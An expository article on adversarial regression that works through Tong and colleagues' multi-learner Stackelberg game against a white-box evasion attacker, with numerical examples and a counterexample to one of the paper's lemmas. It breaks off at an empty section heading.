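# Robust optimisation as the equilibrium of regression learners facing a white-box test-time attacker

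## Several regression models and one attacker: the background

Adversarial regression is the study of models that predict a number from data while somebody tries to make the prediction wrong. The number might be a score from 0 to 10 for how likely a file is to be malicious, and the attacker might be the file's author. Often the attacker faces many models at once. Spammers send one message template everywhere, and malware authors build one file that should get past most of its targets. Each targeted organisation has its own scoring model, usually trained on data similar to the others'. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues, 2018) models this situation as a game between several organisations, called learners, and a single attacker. It combines the game with worst-case optimisation to derive a way of fitting models that should hold up better under attack.

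### Fitting a linear model

Suppose a learner has m files whose true scores it knows. Each file comes with d numbers, its features. A linear model multiplies every feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Write X for the table with one row per file and one column per feature, y for the column of true scores and θ for the column of coefficients. Then Xθ is the column of predictions, and the squared loss is

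‖Xθ − y‖²,

where ‖v‖² means the sum of the squares of the entries of v. Squaring keeps misses in opposite directions from cancelling, and it makes one large miss cost more than several small ones with the same total.

Ordinary least squares picks the θ with the smallest squared loss. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero, which gives the equations XᵀXθ = Xᵀy (Xᵀ is X with rows and columns swapped). For example, if two files have a single feature with values 1 and 2, and true scores 2 and 3, the loss is (θ − 2)² + (2θ − 3)² = 5θ² − 16θ + 13, which is lowest at θ = 1.6, where it equals 0.2.

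Least squares runs into trouble when some features nearly duplicate others. Very different coefficients then fit almost equally well, and small accidents in the data decide between them. Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard proposed in 1970, adds a charge for long coefficient vectors:

min over θ of ‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ‖².

In the two-file example the ridge coefficient is 8/(5 + μ), so a penalty of μ = 5 halves it to 0.8. The lasso, which Tibshirani introduced in 1996, charges for absolute values instead:

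min over θ of ‖Xθ − y‖² + ν‖θ‖₁,

where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and ν is the weight of the penalty. For the two files this gives θ = (16 − ν)/10 until ν reaches 16, and exactly zero from there on. The ridge coefficient, by contrast, keeps shrinking as μ grows and never gets to zero. With many features the lasso therefore drops some of them altogether, while ridge keeps them all and shrinks them.

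Both penalties pull the coefficients toward zero even when the true ones are large, but they also make the estimates vary less from one sample to the next. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) illustrates this trade-off for ridge in a simulation with 100 data points and 54 features. With a suitable penalty, the ridge coefficients lie much closer to the true values than the widely scattered least-squares coefficients, and they predict better.

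Learners usually choose μ or ν by cross-validation. They split the training data into k equal parts. For each candidate value, they fit the model on all but one part, measure its loss on the part left out, and repeat this for every part. They then keep the value with the lowest average loss. Tong and colleagues chose the penalties for ridge and lasso this way before comparing both with their own method. But none of the k parts contains an attack, so cross-validation selects a penalty that suits ordinary noise and would suit an attacker only by chance.

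Later arguments rely heavily on convexity. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and strictly convex if the line runs above the graph everywhere between those points. The parabola 5θ² − 16θ + 13 is strictly convex. A strictly convex function has at most one minimiser. If two different coefficient vectors both gave the lowest value, the graph halfway between them would lie below the line joining the two corresponding points on the graph, so the function would take a value lower than its lowest, which is impossible.

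A strictly convex function has at most one minimum, and some, such as eˣ, have none. Ridge regression with μ > 0 is always strictly convex and always has a solution. Least squares is strictly convex only if no column of X is a linear combination of the others, which Tong and colleagues assume. Even without strictness, every local minimum of a convex function is global, so a descent algorithm cannot get stuck at a suboptimal one.

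### Tampering with the inputs

All of this supposes that future files will resemble past ones. An attacker can break that assumption at two stages, and the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, names the attacks accordingly. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the learner ends up with a bad model. In an evasion attack, the learner has already trained its model on clean data, and the attacker changes the inputs at prediction time. Padding a spam message with harmless words is an evasion attack, as is the attack that Tong and colleagues study.

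If an attacker shifts the features of a file by δ, a linear model's prediction moves by δᵀθ, the sum of each shift times its coefficient. This can never exceed ‖δ‖ times ‖θ‖, so shrinking θ limits how far a given shift can move the prediction. In the two-file example, an attacker who wants to lower a score by 1.6 has to move the feature by 1 when θ = 1.6, and by 2 when ridge regression has cut θ to 0.8. But the smaller θ also raises the squared loss on the untouched files from 0.2 to 3.4. How much a learner should shrink θ depends on what the attacker wants and how much the attacker can tamper with the files.

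A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. In the game of Tong and colleagues, this means seeing every learner's coefficients before choosing the attack. NIST calls such assumptions very strong and says the main reason for making them is to test a system against the worst case. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that the first work in this field relied on such assumptions, which they considered unrealistic. But they also gave efficient algorithms by which an attacker can reverse-engineer a linear classifier well enough to attack it, which weakens their objection. A linear regression model that reports its exact score is even easier to reverse-engineer. An attacker who can submit d linearly independent inputs gets d linear equations in the d unknown coefficients, and can solve them.

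Real attackers seem to use simpler methods. NIST describes a case study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything. The white-box attacker therefore represents the best-informed opponent rather than the usual one. NIST also reports that attacks built on one model often work on another, so an attacker who has seen only one organisation's filter can still sensibly use a single template against many.

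### One learner against one attacker

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game. Spammers had learned to insert harmless words into messages and to break up suspicious words with punctuation. When filters adapted, spammers found new tricks. The game has two players, a classifier (a model that predicts a category, here spam or not spam) and an adversary who loses utility for each feature changed and gains utility when spam gets through.

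The standard solution of such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If player i has cost cᵢ and chooses θᵢ, and θ₋ᵢ stands for everybody else's choices, the starred choices are a Nash equilibrium when

cᵢ(θᵢ*, θ₋ᵢ*) ≤ cᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every alternative θᵢ.

Driving on a two-way road is an everyday example of a game with two equilibria. If everybody keeps to the left, no driver gains by switching to the right, and the same is true in reverse. Either equilibrium works well, but drivers collide head-on if some keep left and others keep right.

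Dalvi and colleagues concluded that computing a Nash equilibrium of their game would generally be intractable. Instead, they worked out the adversary's best attack on a classifier that does not account for attacks, and then the classifier's best response to that attack. Both calculations assume that each side knows the other's costs, which they acknowledge is unlikely in practice.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, raise a different concern about Nash equilibria. They argue that a learner can safely play one if the adversary is rational and plays it too, if there is only one equilibrium, and if the adversary knows nothing about the learner's model before acting. When there are two equilibria, as when drivers choose which side of the road to use, each player may follow a different one and both do badly. The last condition fails if a spammer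 can test messages on the filter.

They therefore made the learner move first in a Stackelberg game, where a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds after seeing it. For example, when two children share a cake by the rule "one cuts, the other picks", the one who cuts knows the other will take the larger piece, and so cuts evenly. The learner can anticipate the attacker in the same way. If X*(θ) is the attacker's best response to the coefficients θ, the learner looks for the θ that minimises its own cost c(θ, X*(θ)).

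This is difficult to solve because one optimisation problem is now nested inside another. Such problems are NP-hard even when all their objectives and constraints are linear, so no known algorithm solves all of them in reasonable time. Brückner and Scheffer reduced the nested problem to a single one for a special class with smooth losses, but that single problem is generally not convex, and their method guarantees only a locally optimal answer.

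Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, extended the approach from classification to regression. They also dropped the assumption that the learner knows the adversary's aims exactly, and instead gave it a probability distribution over them. They found conditions under which the resulting game has a single equilibrium. More recently, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, presented a fast solver for the one-learner game with squared losses and proved that it reaches the global optimum.

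### Preparing for the worst case

Robust optimisation does without a theory of what the attacker wants. The learner names a set U of disturbances that might hit the data, called the uncertainty set, and chooses the model whose worst loss over that set is smallest:

min over θ of [ max over Δ in U of ‖y − (X + Δ)θ‖² ].

Reading the formula from the inside out, we first find the disturbance Δ that causes the greatest loss for each candidate θ. We then choose the θ for which that loss is lowest.

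The choice of U strongly affects the learned model. If U is too small, the model remains exposed to attack, but if it is too large, the model becomes useless. For the two files from before, if each feature value may move by up to 1 in either direction, the best coefficient is 1.5, close to the least-squares value of 1.6, and the worst-case loss is 6.25. If each value may move by up to 2, the best coefficient is 0, so the learner ignores the feature and accepts a loss of 13 whatever the attacker does.

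Despite this danger, the method has a good practical record. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, illustrate it with an investor who spreads money over ten risky assets, using 300 months of past returns. They solved 600 robust versions of the problem in a little under ten minutes, while eight versions of the exact problem, which works with the probability of a loss, took about 5.2 hours. When they randomly changed the returns by up to 2 per cent, at least one of the robust approaches beat the exact solution in every case.

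Brückner and Scheffer were less keen on worst-case reasoning for spam and fraud. A fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details, which is not the exact opposite of an email provider's goal of catching spam without blocking legitimate mail. A learner that assumes its attacker is purely malicious may give up accuracy to defend against attacks that nobody has a reason to launch.

### Several learners, one shared attack

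Tong and colleagues extended the Stackelberg game to several leaders. In their model, n learners choose their coefficients simultaneously. The attacker then sees all n models and makes one set of changes to the test inputs for all of them, balancing the size of the changes against how close the predictions come to its target. The learners are Stackelberg leaders because they move before the attacker. Each learner's choice also affects the altered inputs that all the others receive, so the learners are in a Nash equilibrium with one another. Stevens and Lowd had studied in 2013 how to attack several linear classifiers at once, but not how the classifiers' owners should respond to one another. Earlier research on security games had included several defenders but given them much simpler choices, such as which of a few targets to protect.

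The true loss of a learner in this game is hard to work with because it contains the inverse of a matrix that depends on every learner's coefficients. Tong and colleagues replace it with a simpler upper bound and study the approximate game that results. They claim that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which all learners choose the same coefficients. If so, the learners cannot miscoordinate by aiming for different equilibria. But the claim covers only the approximate game, and by itself it does not establish whether the original game has any equilibria, or how many.

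They claim that each learner can compute the equilibrium coefficients alone by solving one convex problem, which minimises squared loss plus a penalty on the fourth power of the length of θ. A learner doesn't need access to the others' models, but it does need the number of learners and at least an estimate of the attacker's target, costs and frequency of attack.

The remaining claim is that the equilibrium is robust. Tong and colleagues support it with a theorem and experiments. The theorem states that the equilibrium coefficients also solve a robust optimisation problem of the min-max form above. In the experiments, on wine ratings, Boston house prices and PDF malware, their model generally makes smaller errors under attack than least squares, ridge or lasso. The theorem is the more surprising result, because the attacker in the game has a target and is penalised for every change, so it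 is not trying to do the greatest possible harm. If the theorem holds, the model learned against this attacker is also the best protection against the greatest possible harm within some uncertainty set, and its practical value depends on which set that is.

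## Specifying the attacker and computing the attack

To compute the equilibrium coefficients, a learner needs its training data and four other quantities. The attack target z is a column listing the prediction the attacker wants for each file. The attack share β is the probability that the attacker has altered a given test file. The attack cost λ is the weight the attacker puts on squared change to the inputs, so a small λ means a strong attacker. The learner also needs the number of learners n, because a single attack has to work against all of them.

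The target depends on who is attacking and why. In one experiment, Tong and colleagues imagine wine sellers who want better quality scores, and they set the target 4.05 points above each wine's true score, capped at 10, the top of the scale. For PDF files, they set it 5.32 points below the true score if the file is malicious and at the true score if it is harmless. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) instead describes a wine brand that sabotages a rival by hacking its scoring system, with a target of 0 for every bottle. In each case the attacker dislikes overshooting the target as much as falling short of it. This is a little odd for a malware author, who would probably not mind if a file looked even safer than planned.

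### The two costs

Write X' for the inputs after the attack. Learner i, with coefficients θᵢ, has the cost

cᵢ = β‖X'θᵢ − y‖² + (1 − β)‖Xθᵢ − y‖².

This is the loss on altered inputs and the loss on untouched ones, weighted by how often each occurs. The attacker has the cost

cₐ = Σᵢ ‖X'θᵢ − z‖² + λ‖X' − X‖²,

where the sum runs over the n learners and ‖X' − X‖² adds up the squares of all the changes to all the features. Nobody has the test files yet when the learners choose their models, so the learners evaluate both costs on the training data and simulate the attack there.

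The attack share β does not appear in the attacker's cost cₐ and isn't needed there, because cₐ is a sum of separate costs, one for each file, and the best way to alter one file does not depend on whether the attacker alters the others. For given models, β therefore determines how much the attack matters to the learners but does not change the attack.

The two files from the background section will serve as a running example. They have a single feature with values x = (1, 2) and true scores y = (2, 3). Five learners score them, and the attacker wants every score to come out two points too high, so z = (4, 5). Least squares gives θ = 1.6, with a loss of 0.2 on the clean files. Two different attackers will be useful:

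| | Attack share β | Attack cost λ |
|---|---|---|
| Threat A | 1 | 4 |
| Threat B | 0.25 | 2 |

Under threat A, the attacker alters every test file. Under threat B, it alters only one file in four, but the penalty for the same change is half as large.

### The attacker's best response

With one feature, the calculation is short. For a file with feature value x and target z, the attacker looks for the new value x' that minimises Σᵢ(θᵢx' − z)² + λ(x' − x)². The derivative with respect to x' is 2Σᵢθᵢ(θᵢx' − z) + 2λ(x' − x). Setting it to zero and solving for x' gives

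x' = (λx + zΣᵢθᵢ) / (λ + Σᵢθᵢ²).

With several features, the steps are the same but the quantities are matrices. The gradient of the attacker's cost with respect to X' is

2Σᵢ(X'θᵢ − z)θᵢᵀ + 2λ(X' − X).

Setting this to zero and collecting the terms with X' on one side gives

X'(λI + Σᵢθᵢθᵢᵀ) = λX + zΣᵢθᵢᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, and θᵢθᵢᵀ is the d-by-d table of products of every pair of learner i's coefficients. To isolate X', we need the matrix in brackets to have an inverse. It does, because for any nonzero column u,

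uᵀ(λI + Σᵢθᵢθᵢᵀ)u = λ‖u‖² + Σᵢ(θᵢᵀu)²,

which is positive whenever λ is, so the matrix cannot send u to zero. The best response is therefore

X* = (λX + zΣᵢθᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢθᵢθᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

The attacker's cost is strictly convex, again because λ is positive, so X* is its only minimum.

In the game of Tong and colleagues, the penalty on changing the input makes the best attack unique, so the learner needs no assumption about how the attacker breaks ties. Without the penalty, if a single learner used two features with coefficients (1, 1), any input whose two features add up to the target would be a perfect attack, and the learner could not predict which one to expect. This problem arises in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025), where the attacker incurs no penalty as long as the altered data stay similar enough to the original. The learner there assumes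 that the attacker picks, among its equally good attacks, the one that hurts the learner most.

### How large coefficients give the attacker control

The formula for X* becomes much easier to read if all n learners use the same coefficients θ. The condition for the best response is then X'(λI + nθθᵀ) = λX + nzθᵀ. Multiplying both sides by θ from the right turns θᵀθ into ‖θ‖² and gives

(λ + n‖θ‖²)X'θ = λXθ + n‖θ‖²z.

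Dividing by the bracket, we find that the prediction after the attack is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the attacker's target:

X*θ = (1 − w)Xθ + wz, with w = n‖θ‖² / (λ + n‖θ‖²).

The weight w measures the attacker's control. When the coefficients are close to zero, so is w, and the attack barely changes the predictions. As the coefficients grow, w approaches 1 and the predictions approach the values the attacker wants. For n = 1, this is the weighted average that Wei and colleagues start from in the one-learner game.

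Dividing the top and bottom of w by n gives ‖θ‖²/(λ/n + ‖θ‖²). Five identical learners with an attack cost of λ = 4 are therefore as exposed as a single learner with λ = 0.8, because the attacker incurs the cost of each change once but gains from its effect on all five learners.

That discount depends on the models being alike. If the learners' coefficient vectors are orthogonal, for instance because each learner relies on a different feature, the same calculation gives learner i a weight of ‖θᵢ‖²/(λ + ‖θᵢ‖²). The factor n disappears because moving the input along one learner's coefficient vector doesn't change the other learners' predictions.

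Now let all five learners use the least-squares coefficient 1.6 under threat A. Then nθ² = 5 × 2.56 = 12.8, and w = 12.8/16.8, or about 0.76. The honest predictions are 1.6 and 3.2. The attack pulls them about three quarters of the way towards 4 and 5, to 3.43 and 4.57. To get there, the attacker moves the inputs from 1 and 2 to 2.14 and 2.86. Each learner's loss rises from 0.2 to

(3.43 − 2)² + (4.57 − 3)² ≈ 4.51.

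The attacker could have hit its target exactly by moving the inputs to 2.5 and 3.125, but its loss would then have been 14.1, compared with 10.7 for the attack it chose and 45 for leaving the files alone. If only one organisation had been using the model, w would have been 0.39 and the organisation's loss 1.10.

Under threat B, the attacker faces a smaller penalty for changing files, so w rises to 0.86 and the loss on altered files rises to 5.89. But three in four files are unaltered, so each learner's average loss is only 0.25 × 5.89 + 0.75 × 0.2 ≈ 1.62.

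Would the learners do better with smaller coefficients? If all five switch to θ = 0.8, the ridge coefficient from the background section, threat A's weight falls from 0.76 to 0.44 and the loss under attack from 4.51 to 0.06. This looks almost too good, and the reduction in w explains only part of it. The error after the attack is

X*θ − y = (1 − w)(Xθ − y) + w(z − y).

With θ = 0.8, the predictions without an attack are too low by 1.2 and 1.4. The attacker pushes them up, which nearly cancels these errors. This works only if the attack happens and aims upwards. Under threat B there is usually no attack, and the same coefficient gives each learner a loss of 2.82, compared with 1.62 for least squares.

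### The game among the learners

The learners choose their coefficients from a common set Θ, which Tong and colleagues assume to be nonempty, closed, bounded and convex (the line between any two of its points stays inside it). A multi-learner Stackelberg equilibrium consists of coefficients θ₁*, …, θₙ* and altered inputs X* that satisfy two conditions. The altered inputs are the attacker's best response to the coefficients. And for every learner i, the choice θᵢ* minimises

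cᵢ(θᵢ, X*(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ*)) over all θᵢ in Θ,

where θ₋ᵢ* stands for the other learners' equilibrium choices and X*(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ*) for the attacker's best response to the whole collection.

Under the second condition, a learner considering a switch to another model holds only the other learners' models fixed and works out how the attacker would change its attack in response. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium among all n + 1 players, the learner would also hold the altered inputs fixed.

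Because the attacker's response is a known formula, the learners can put it into their own costs:

cᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) = β‖X*(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)θᵢ − y‖² + (1 − β)‖Xθᵢ − y‖².

This expression no longer contains the attacker's decision, which leaves a game among n learners who choose simultaneously. The Nash equilibria of this game, each paired with the matching X*, are exactly the multi-learner Stackelberg equilibria of the original game. They are hard to find because the new cost contains a matrix inverse.

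Morri, Le Cadre and Brotcorne (2025), in *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games*, define games with several leaders and one follower more generally, and also assume that the follower has a single best response. They allow a leader's cost to depend directly on the other leaders' actions, as it would for companies bidding in the same market, whereas the learners of Tong and colleagues affect one another only through the attacker. If β = 0, the learners' game splits into n separate least-squares problems.

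If β is positive, one learner's choice can do the others considerable harm. Suppose that all five use θ = 1.6 under threat A and one of them switches to 0.8. The sum of the coefficients is now 7.2 and the sum of their squares 10.88, so the attacker moves the inputs to

(4 × 1 + 4 × 7.2)/14.88 ≈ 2.20 and (4 × 2 + 5 × 7.2)/14.88 ≈ 2.96.

This is further than before, because a model with a smaller coefficient needs a larger change. The learner who switched cuts its loss from 4.51 to 0.46, while the loss of each of the other four rises to 5.33. All learners using least squares is therefore not an equilibrium under this threat, and a learner who protects itself can make the attack on its neighbours worse.

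### Complete information

The model assumes that the attacker knows every learner's coefficients and that the learners know β, λ, z and n. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, call a fully informed attacker "usually a pessimistic approximation of reality", because neither email providers nor credit card companies publish full descriptions of their defences. A fully informed attacker is a more reasonable assumption for a model that anyone can query or that a company ships inside a product.

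The assumption that the learners know the attack parameters is harder to defend. Tong and colleagues themselves call complete information about β and λ a strong assumption and relax it in their experiments. An organisation with good records of past attacks may be able to estimate all three parameters, but recent data do not always help. Brückner and colleagues tried to choose the attacker's cost weight for a spam filter by testing candidate values on newer mail. Changing the value made almost no difference on that mail, so they could not tell which value would suit later mail.

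At least two approaches relax the assumption. Großhans and colleagues put a probability distribution over the attacker's aims (see the background section). Morri and colleagues let each leader form a conjecture, a function that predicts how the others will react to its choice. They prove that a leader's cost then differs from its cost at a true Stackelberg equilibrium by at most a constant times the distance between the leaders' choices in the two cases. The bound is reassuring only if the conjectures lead the leaders close to the equilibrium, which the bound alone cannot establish.

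Even a fully informed attacker may not calculate perfectly. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) models an attacker that responds noisily, with a parameter that ranges from purely random choice to an exact best response. In that model, the defender can do better against a nearly random attacker than in the Stackelberg equilibrium. This result does not carry over to regression, where random changes to an input also make the prediction worse. If the attacker under threat A misses its best response by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, a least-squares learner's expected loss rises by 1.6² × 0.5² = 0.64 for each file, from 4.51 to 5.79 in total.

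### The same training data

The model assumes that all n learners have the same X and y in their cost functions. This is roughly true if they train on the same public collection of labelled files or buy their data from the same supplier. It fails if, say, one email provider serves mostly companies and another mostly students, because their legitimate mail will look different.

The formula for X* still holds under such differences because it depends only on the learners' coefficients and the files under attack. But the learners no longer face identical problems, so they have no reason to choose identical coefficients. The simple weight w then no longer applies, and neither does the argument that each learner can find the equilibrium by solving a problem that involves only its own data.

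### The squared cost of change

Changing a file usually has a drawback for the attacker. Brückner and colleagues point out that a spammer who alters a message may distort the information it is meant to deliver. A squared cost makes sense if small edits are harmless and large ones quickly ruin the message or attract attention.

Less plausibly, the squared cost also implies that an attacker who faces a single learner with nonzero coefficients will alter every file whose prediction is not already on target, however large λ is. This is because the derivative of the cost is zero at X' = X, so a tiny first change adds almost nothing to it. If each edit had a fixed cost, as in the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, the attacker would leave some files alone. A fixed cost better suits features such as the presence of a word, which a spammer cannot change by a small amount.

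The same cost weight λ applies to all features and all files, so the units matter. If a learner records a distance in metres instead of kilometres, the same falsification costs the attacker a million times as much. Rescaling the features before training helps, but only if typical changes in different features are about equally costly to the attacker. Naveiro and Ríos Insua allow for differences between files by giving each wine its own weight in the attacker's cost.

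### Free movement in feature space

The attacker may choose any real numbers for the altered features. This is reasonable for moderate changes to measurements that a seller reports and nobody checks. Benfield and colleagues give the example of two houses that are identical except that one is 1 km from the nearest station and the other 4 km. If lying carried no penalty, the owner of the second would claim to live next to the station, and a surveyor would easily notice. The penalty λ discourages such a large lie but does not rule it out, and a strong enough attacker in the model could even report a negative distance. If the learner adds a constant feature of 1 to give its model an intercept, the formula for X* also changes that constant, which no real attacker could do.

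Benfield and colleagues replace the penalty with a limit: the cosine of the angle between the original and altered features must stay above a threshold. In their experiments on wine and house prices, the error was lowest with a threshold of 0.95 and only one or two files under the attacker's control during training. When they gave the simulated attacker many more files, the error eventually rose to about that of ordinary linear regression. The angle is an imperfect measure of plausibility because multiplying all of a file's features by 10 doesn't change it. In the running example, which has one positive feature, the limit would let the attacker report any positive number.

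Real files restrict the attacker even more. Tong and colleagues describe each PDF by 135 numbers and compress these into ten weighted combinations, which their simulated attacker can change at will. A real malware author has to produce a working file, and there may be none with the ten values the formula prescribes. Brückner and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty for spam filters that transform their inputs, where the sender may have to solve a separate non-convex problem to find a message that matches the desired features. An attack computed in feature space can therefore be stronger than any the attacker could send.

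## Replacing each learner's loss with an upper bound

A learner can use the formula for the attacker's best response to calculate its loss for any coefficients it might choose. With the ten features of the PDF experiment, a computer does this almost instantly. Finding the best coefficients is harder, because the coefficients θᵢ appear both inside and outside the formula's matrix inverse.

### A loss that rises and then falls

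With a single learner, we can write the loss on altered files as an explicit ratio:

‖X*θ − y‖² = ‖λ(Xθ − y) + ‖θ‖²(z − y)‖² / (λ + ‖θ‖²)².

*Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh) derives an equivalent ratio, and *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls minimising it a nonconvex fractional program. Both papers nevertheless solve the one-learner problem exactly.

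The running example shows what can go wrong when the loss is not convex. Suppose one learner scores the two files, the attack cost is λ = 4 and the attacker alters everything. The loss is 0.32 at θ = 1, 10.8 at θ = 4, 12.0 at θ = 8 and 10.6 at θ = 16. It rises and then falls, which a convex function cannot do. Beyond θ = 16 it keeps falling towards 8, which is ‖z − y‖², the loss when the attacker gets exactly the predictions it wants. A descent algorithm started at θ = 16 would therefore keep increasing θ and never find the good coefficients near 1.

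Tong and colleagues replace the true cost with an upper bound that is convex in the learner's own coefficients. This makes each learner's problem easy to solve and lets them prove that an equilibrium exists, because the theorem they use requires convex costs.

### Separating one learner from the others

The derivation starts with the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse after a simple change to the matrix. If A has an inverse and u is a column, then

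(A + uuᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹uuᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + uᵀA⁻¹u),

provided that the denominator is not zero. Ordinary numbers give a quick check. With A = 4 and u = 2, the left side is 1/8, and the right side is 1/4 − (4/16)/2, which is also 1/8.

Now take A to be the matrix that the attacker would use if learner i did not exist, A₋ᵢ = λI + Σθⱼθⱼᵀ with the sum over all learners except i. Adding learner i means adding θᵢθᵢᵀ, so the formula applies with u = θᵢ. Write pᵢ for the predictions that model i would make on files altered to deceive only the other learners, and sᵢ for the number θᵢᵀA₋ᵢ⁻¹θᵢ. After some cancellation,

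X*θᵢ = (pᵢ + sᵢz) / (1 + sᵢ).

The prediction is again a weighted average, but the attack on the other learners has already distorted one of the two quantities being averaged. Under threat A (β = 1, λ = 4) with all five learners at θ = 1.6, an attacker who ignored learner i would still move learner i's predictions from 1.6 and 3.2 to 3.33 and 4.49. Targeting learner i as well moves them only a little further, to 3.43 and 4.57, so most of the damage to each learner comes from the attack on the other four.

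The number sᵢ has a simple ceiling. The matrix A₋ᵢ is λI plus terms that can only make uᵀA₋ᵢu larger, so its inverse is at most 1/λ times the identity in the same sense. Hence

sᵢ ≤ ‖θᵢ‖²/λ,

which is the part of their Lemma 2 that Tong and colleagues need for the bound. In the example just given, sᵢ is 0.18 and the ceiling is 0.64. The two are equal when there is only one learner.

### The missing cross term

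Subtracting y from the weighted average gives learner i's error after the attack:

X*θᵢ − y = [(pᵢ − y) + sᵢ(z − y)] / (1 + sᵢ).

In Lemma 3, Tong and colleagues square this and simplify it. They drop the denominator, split the square of the sum into two separate squares, and replace sᵢ with its ceiling. The result is

‖X*θᵢ − y‖² ≤ ‖pᵢ − y‖² + (1/λ²)‖z − y‖²‖θᵢ‖⁴.

Dropping the denominator is valid because it is at least 1, and using the ceiling for sᵢ can only raise the right side. But splitting the square is a mistake. For any two columns a and b,

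‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + 2aᵀb + ‖b‖²,

and the proof leaves out the middle term. Here that term is 2sᵢ(pᵢ − y)ᵀ(z − y), which is positive when the learner's existing errors point, on balance, towards the attacker's target. With several similar learners this is to be expected, because the attack on the others has already pushed pᵢ in that direction.

A direct calculation with one learner and one file shows that the lemma itself is false. Let x = 1, y = 1, z = 3, λ = 10 and θ = 1.2. The honest prediction is 1.2, so the error before the attack is 0.2, and s = 1.44/10 = 0.144. The true loss after the attack is

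((0.2 + 0.144 × 2) / 1.144)² ≈ 0.182,

while the lemma gives an upper bound of

0.2² + 0.144² × 2² ≈ 0.123.

Dropping the denominator raised the loss to 0.238, which is a correct upper bound. Leaving out the cross term then subtracted 0.115, more than the earlier step had added, so the final value is below the original loss and is not an upper bound.

The lemma fails for many coefficients besides those in this example. With one learner and one file, it fails whenever the honest prediction lies strictly between the true score and the target, provided λ is large enough. The prediction lies there, for example, when the model slightly overrates a file and the attacker wants a much higher score.

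With more learners, the gap between sᵢ and its upper bound can hide the mistake. For five learners at θ = 1.6 under threat A, the split squares add up to 4.25, less than the true loss of 4.51. Replacing sᵢ = 0.18 with its upper bound of 0.64 raises the total to 7.27, so the inequality happens to hold.

The proceedings page for Tong and colleagues' paper lists no correction. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem in their one-learner game because they keep the denominator and work with the exact ratio.

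Keeping the denominator also leads to a simple repair. The squared length of a vector is a convex function, so the squared error of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squared errors. Applied to pᵢ and z, this gives

‖X*θᵢ − y‖² ≤ ‖pᵢ − y‖² + (1/λ)‖z − y‖²‖θᵢ‖².

In the counterexample, the repaired bound is 0.04 + 0.144 × 4 = 0.616, which is above 0.182. The repaired penalty uses the square of the length of θᵢ instead of the fourth power, and λ appears only once in the denominator. It is therefore larger than the original penalty when ‖θᵢ‖² is below λ, and smaller when ‖θᵢ‖² is above λ.

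### Removing the other learners

After Lemma 3, pᵢ still depends on the other learners' coefficients. To eliminate this dependence, Tong and colleagues remove the other learners one at a time, until the attacker has no learner left to target and pᵢ becomes Xθᵢ, the prediction on unaltered data.

We can calculate exactly what each removal does. Suppose that an attacker is already targeting some group of learners, with matrix A, and learner j joins the group. Learner i's predictions then change by

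[θⱼᵀA⁻¹θᵢ / (1 + θⱼᵀA⁻¹θⱼ)] × (z − qⱼ),

where qⱼ is what model j would have predicted on the files before joining. The bracket is a single number that measures how strongly an attack on model j carries over to model i. The last factor is the distance that the attacker still wants to move model j's predictions. If model j already gives the attacker what it wants, its arrival changes nothing.

Tong and colleagues don't carry this exact expression through their proof. At each removal they drop denominators, split squares as before, and collect the remaining differences in an unspecified continuous function of all the coefficients. They also replace A⁻¹ with I/λ, which turns θⱼᵀA⁻¹θᵢ into θⱼᵀθᵢ/λ. After the last removal, they weight the loss on altered files by β and the loss on clean files by 1 − β. This gives their Theorem 2:

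cᵢ ≤ ‖Xθᵢ − y‖² + (β/λ²)‖z − y‖² Σⱼ(θⱼᵀθᵢ)² + ε,

where the sum runs over all n learners, including i itself, and ε is a positive constant.

The first term is the ordinary squared loss on untouched files. It has full weight even if β = 1, because the bound on the attacked loss contains it too. The rest, apart from ε, penalises coefficients that make an attack harmful.

The factor ‖z − y‖² measures how far the attacker's targets z are from the true values y. If z = y, the attacker wants correct predictions and the penalty is zero. In the running example, the targets for the two files are each two points too high, so the factor equals 8. Both ‖z − y‖² and the squared loss are sums over the files, so repeating every file in the training set would double both and leave the balance between fit and penalty unchanged.

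The factor β/λ² combines the frequency of attacks with the attacker's strength. Halving λ has the same effect on the penalty as quadrupling β. The factor is 1/4² under threat A and 0.25/2² under threat B. Both equal 1/16, so the approximate game is the same under both threats.

The sum Σⱼ(θⱼᵀθᵢ)² measures how much learner i's model overlaps with all the learners' models, including its own. The j = i term is ‖θᵢ‖⁴. Another learner with the same coefficients adds the same amount, while one with an orthogonal coefficient vector adds nothing. Learner i therefore has a reason to differ from the other learners as well as to use small coefficients.

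This measure of overlap leaves out indirect effects. Suppose learner 1 uses only one feature, learner 2 uses only another, and learner 3 uses both. The overlap between learners 1 and 2 is zero. But if the attacker raises the second feature to deceive learner 2, it also raises learner 3's score, and so has less need to raise the first feature. Learner 2 therefore affects the attack on learner 1 even though their models share no features. The theorem includes all such effects in ε.

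### What the constant hides

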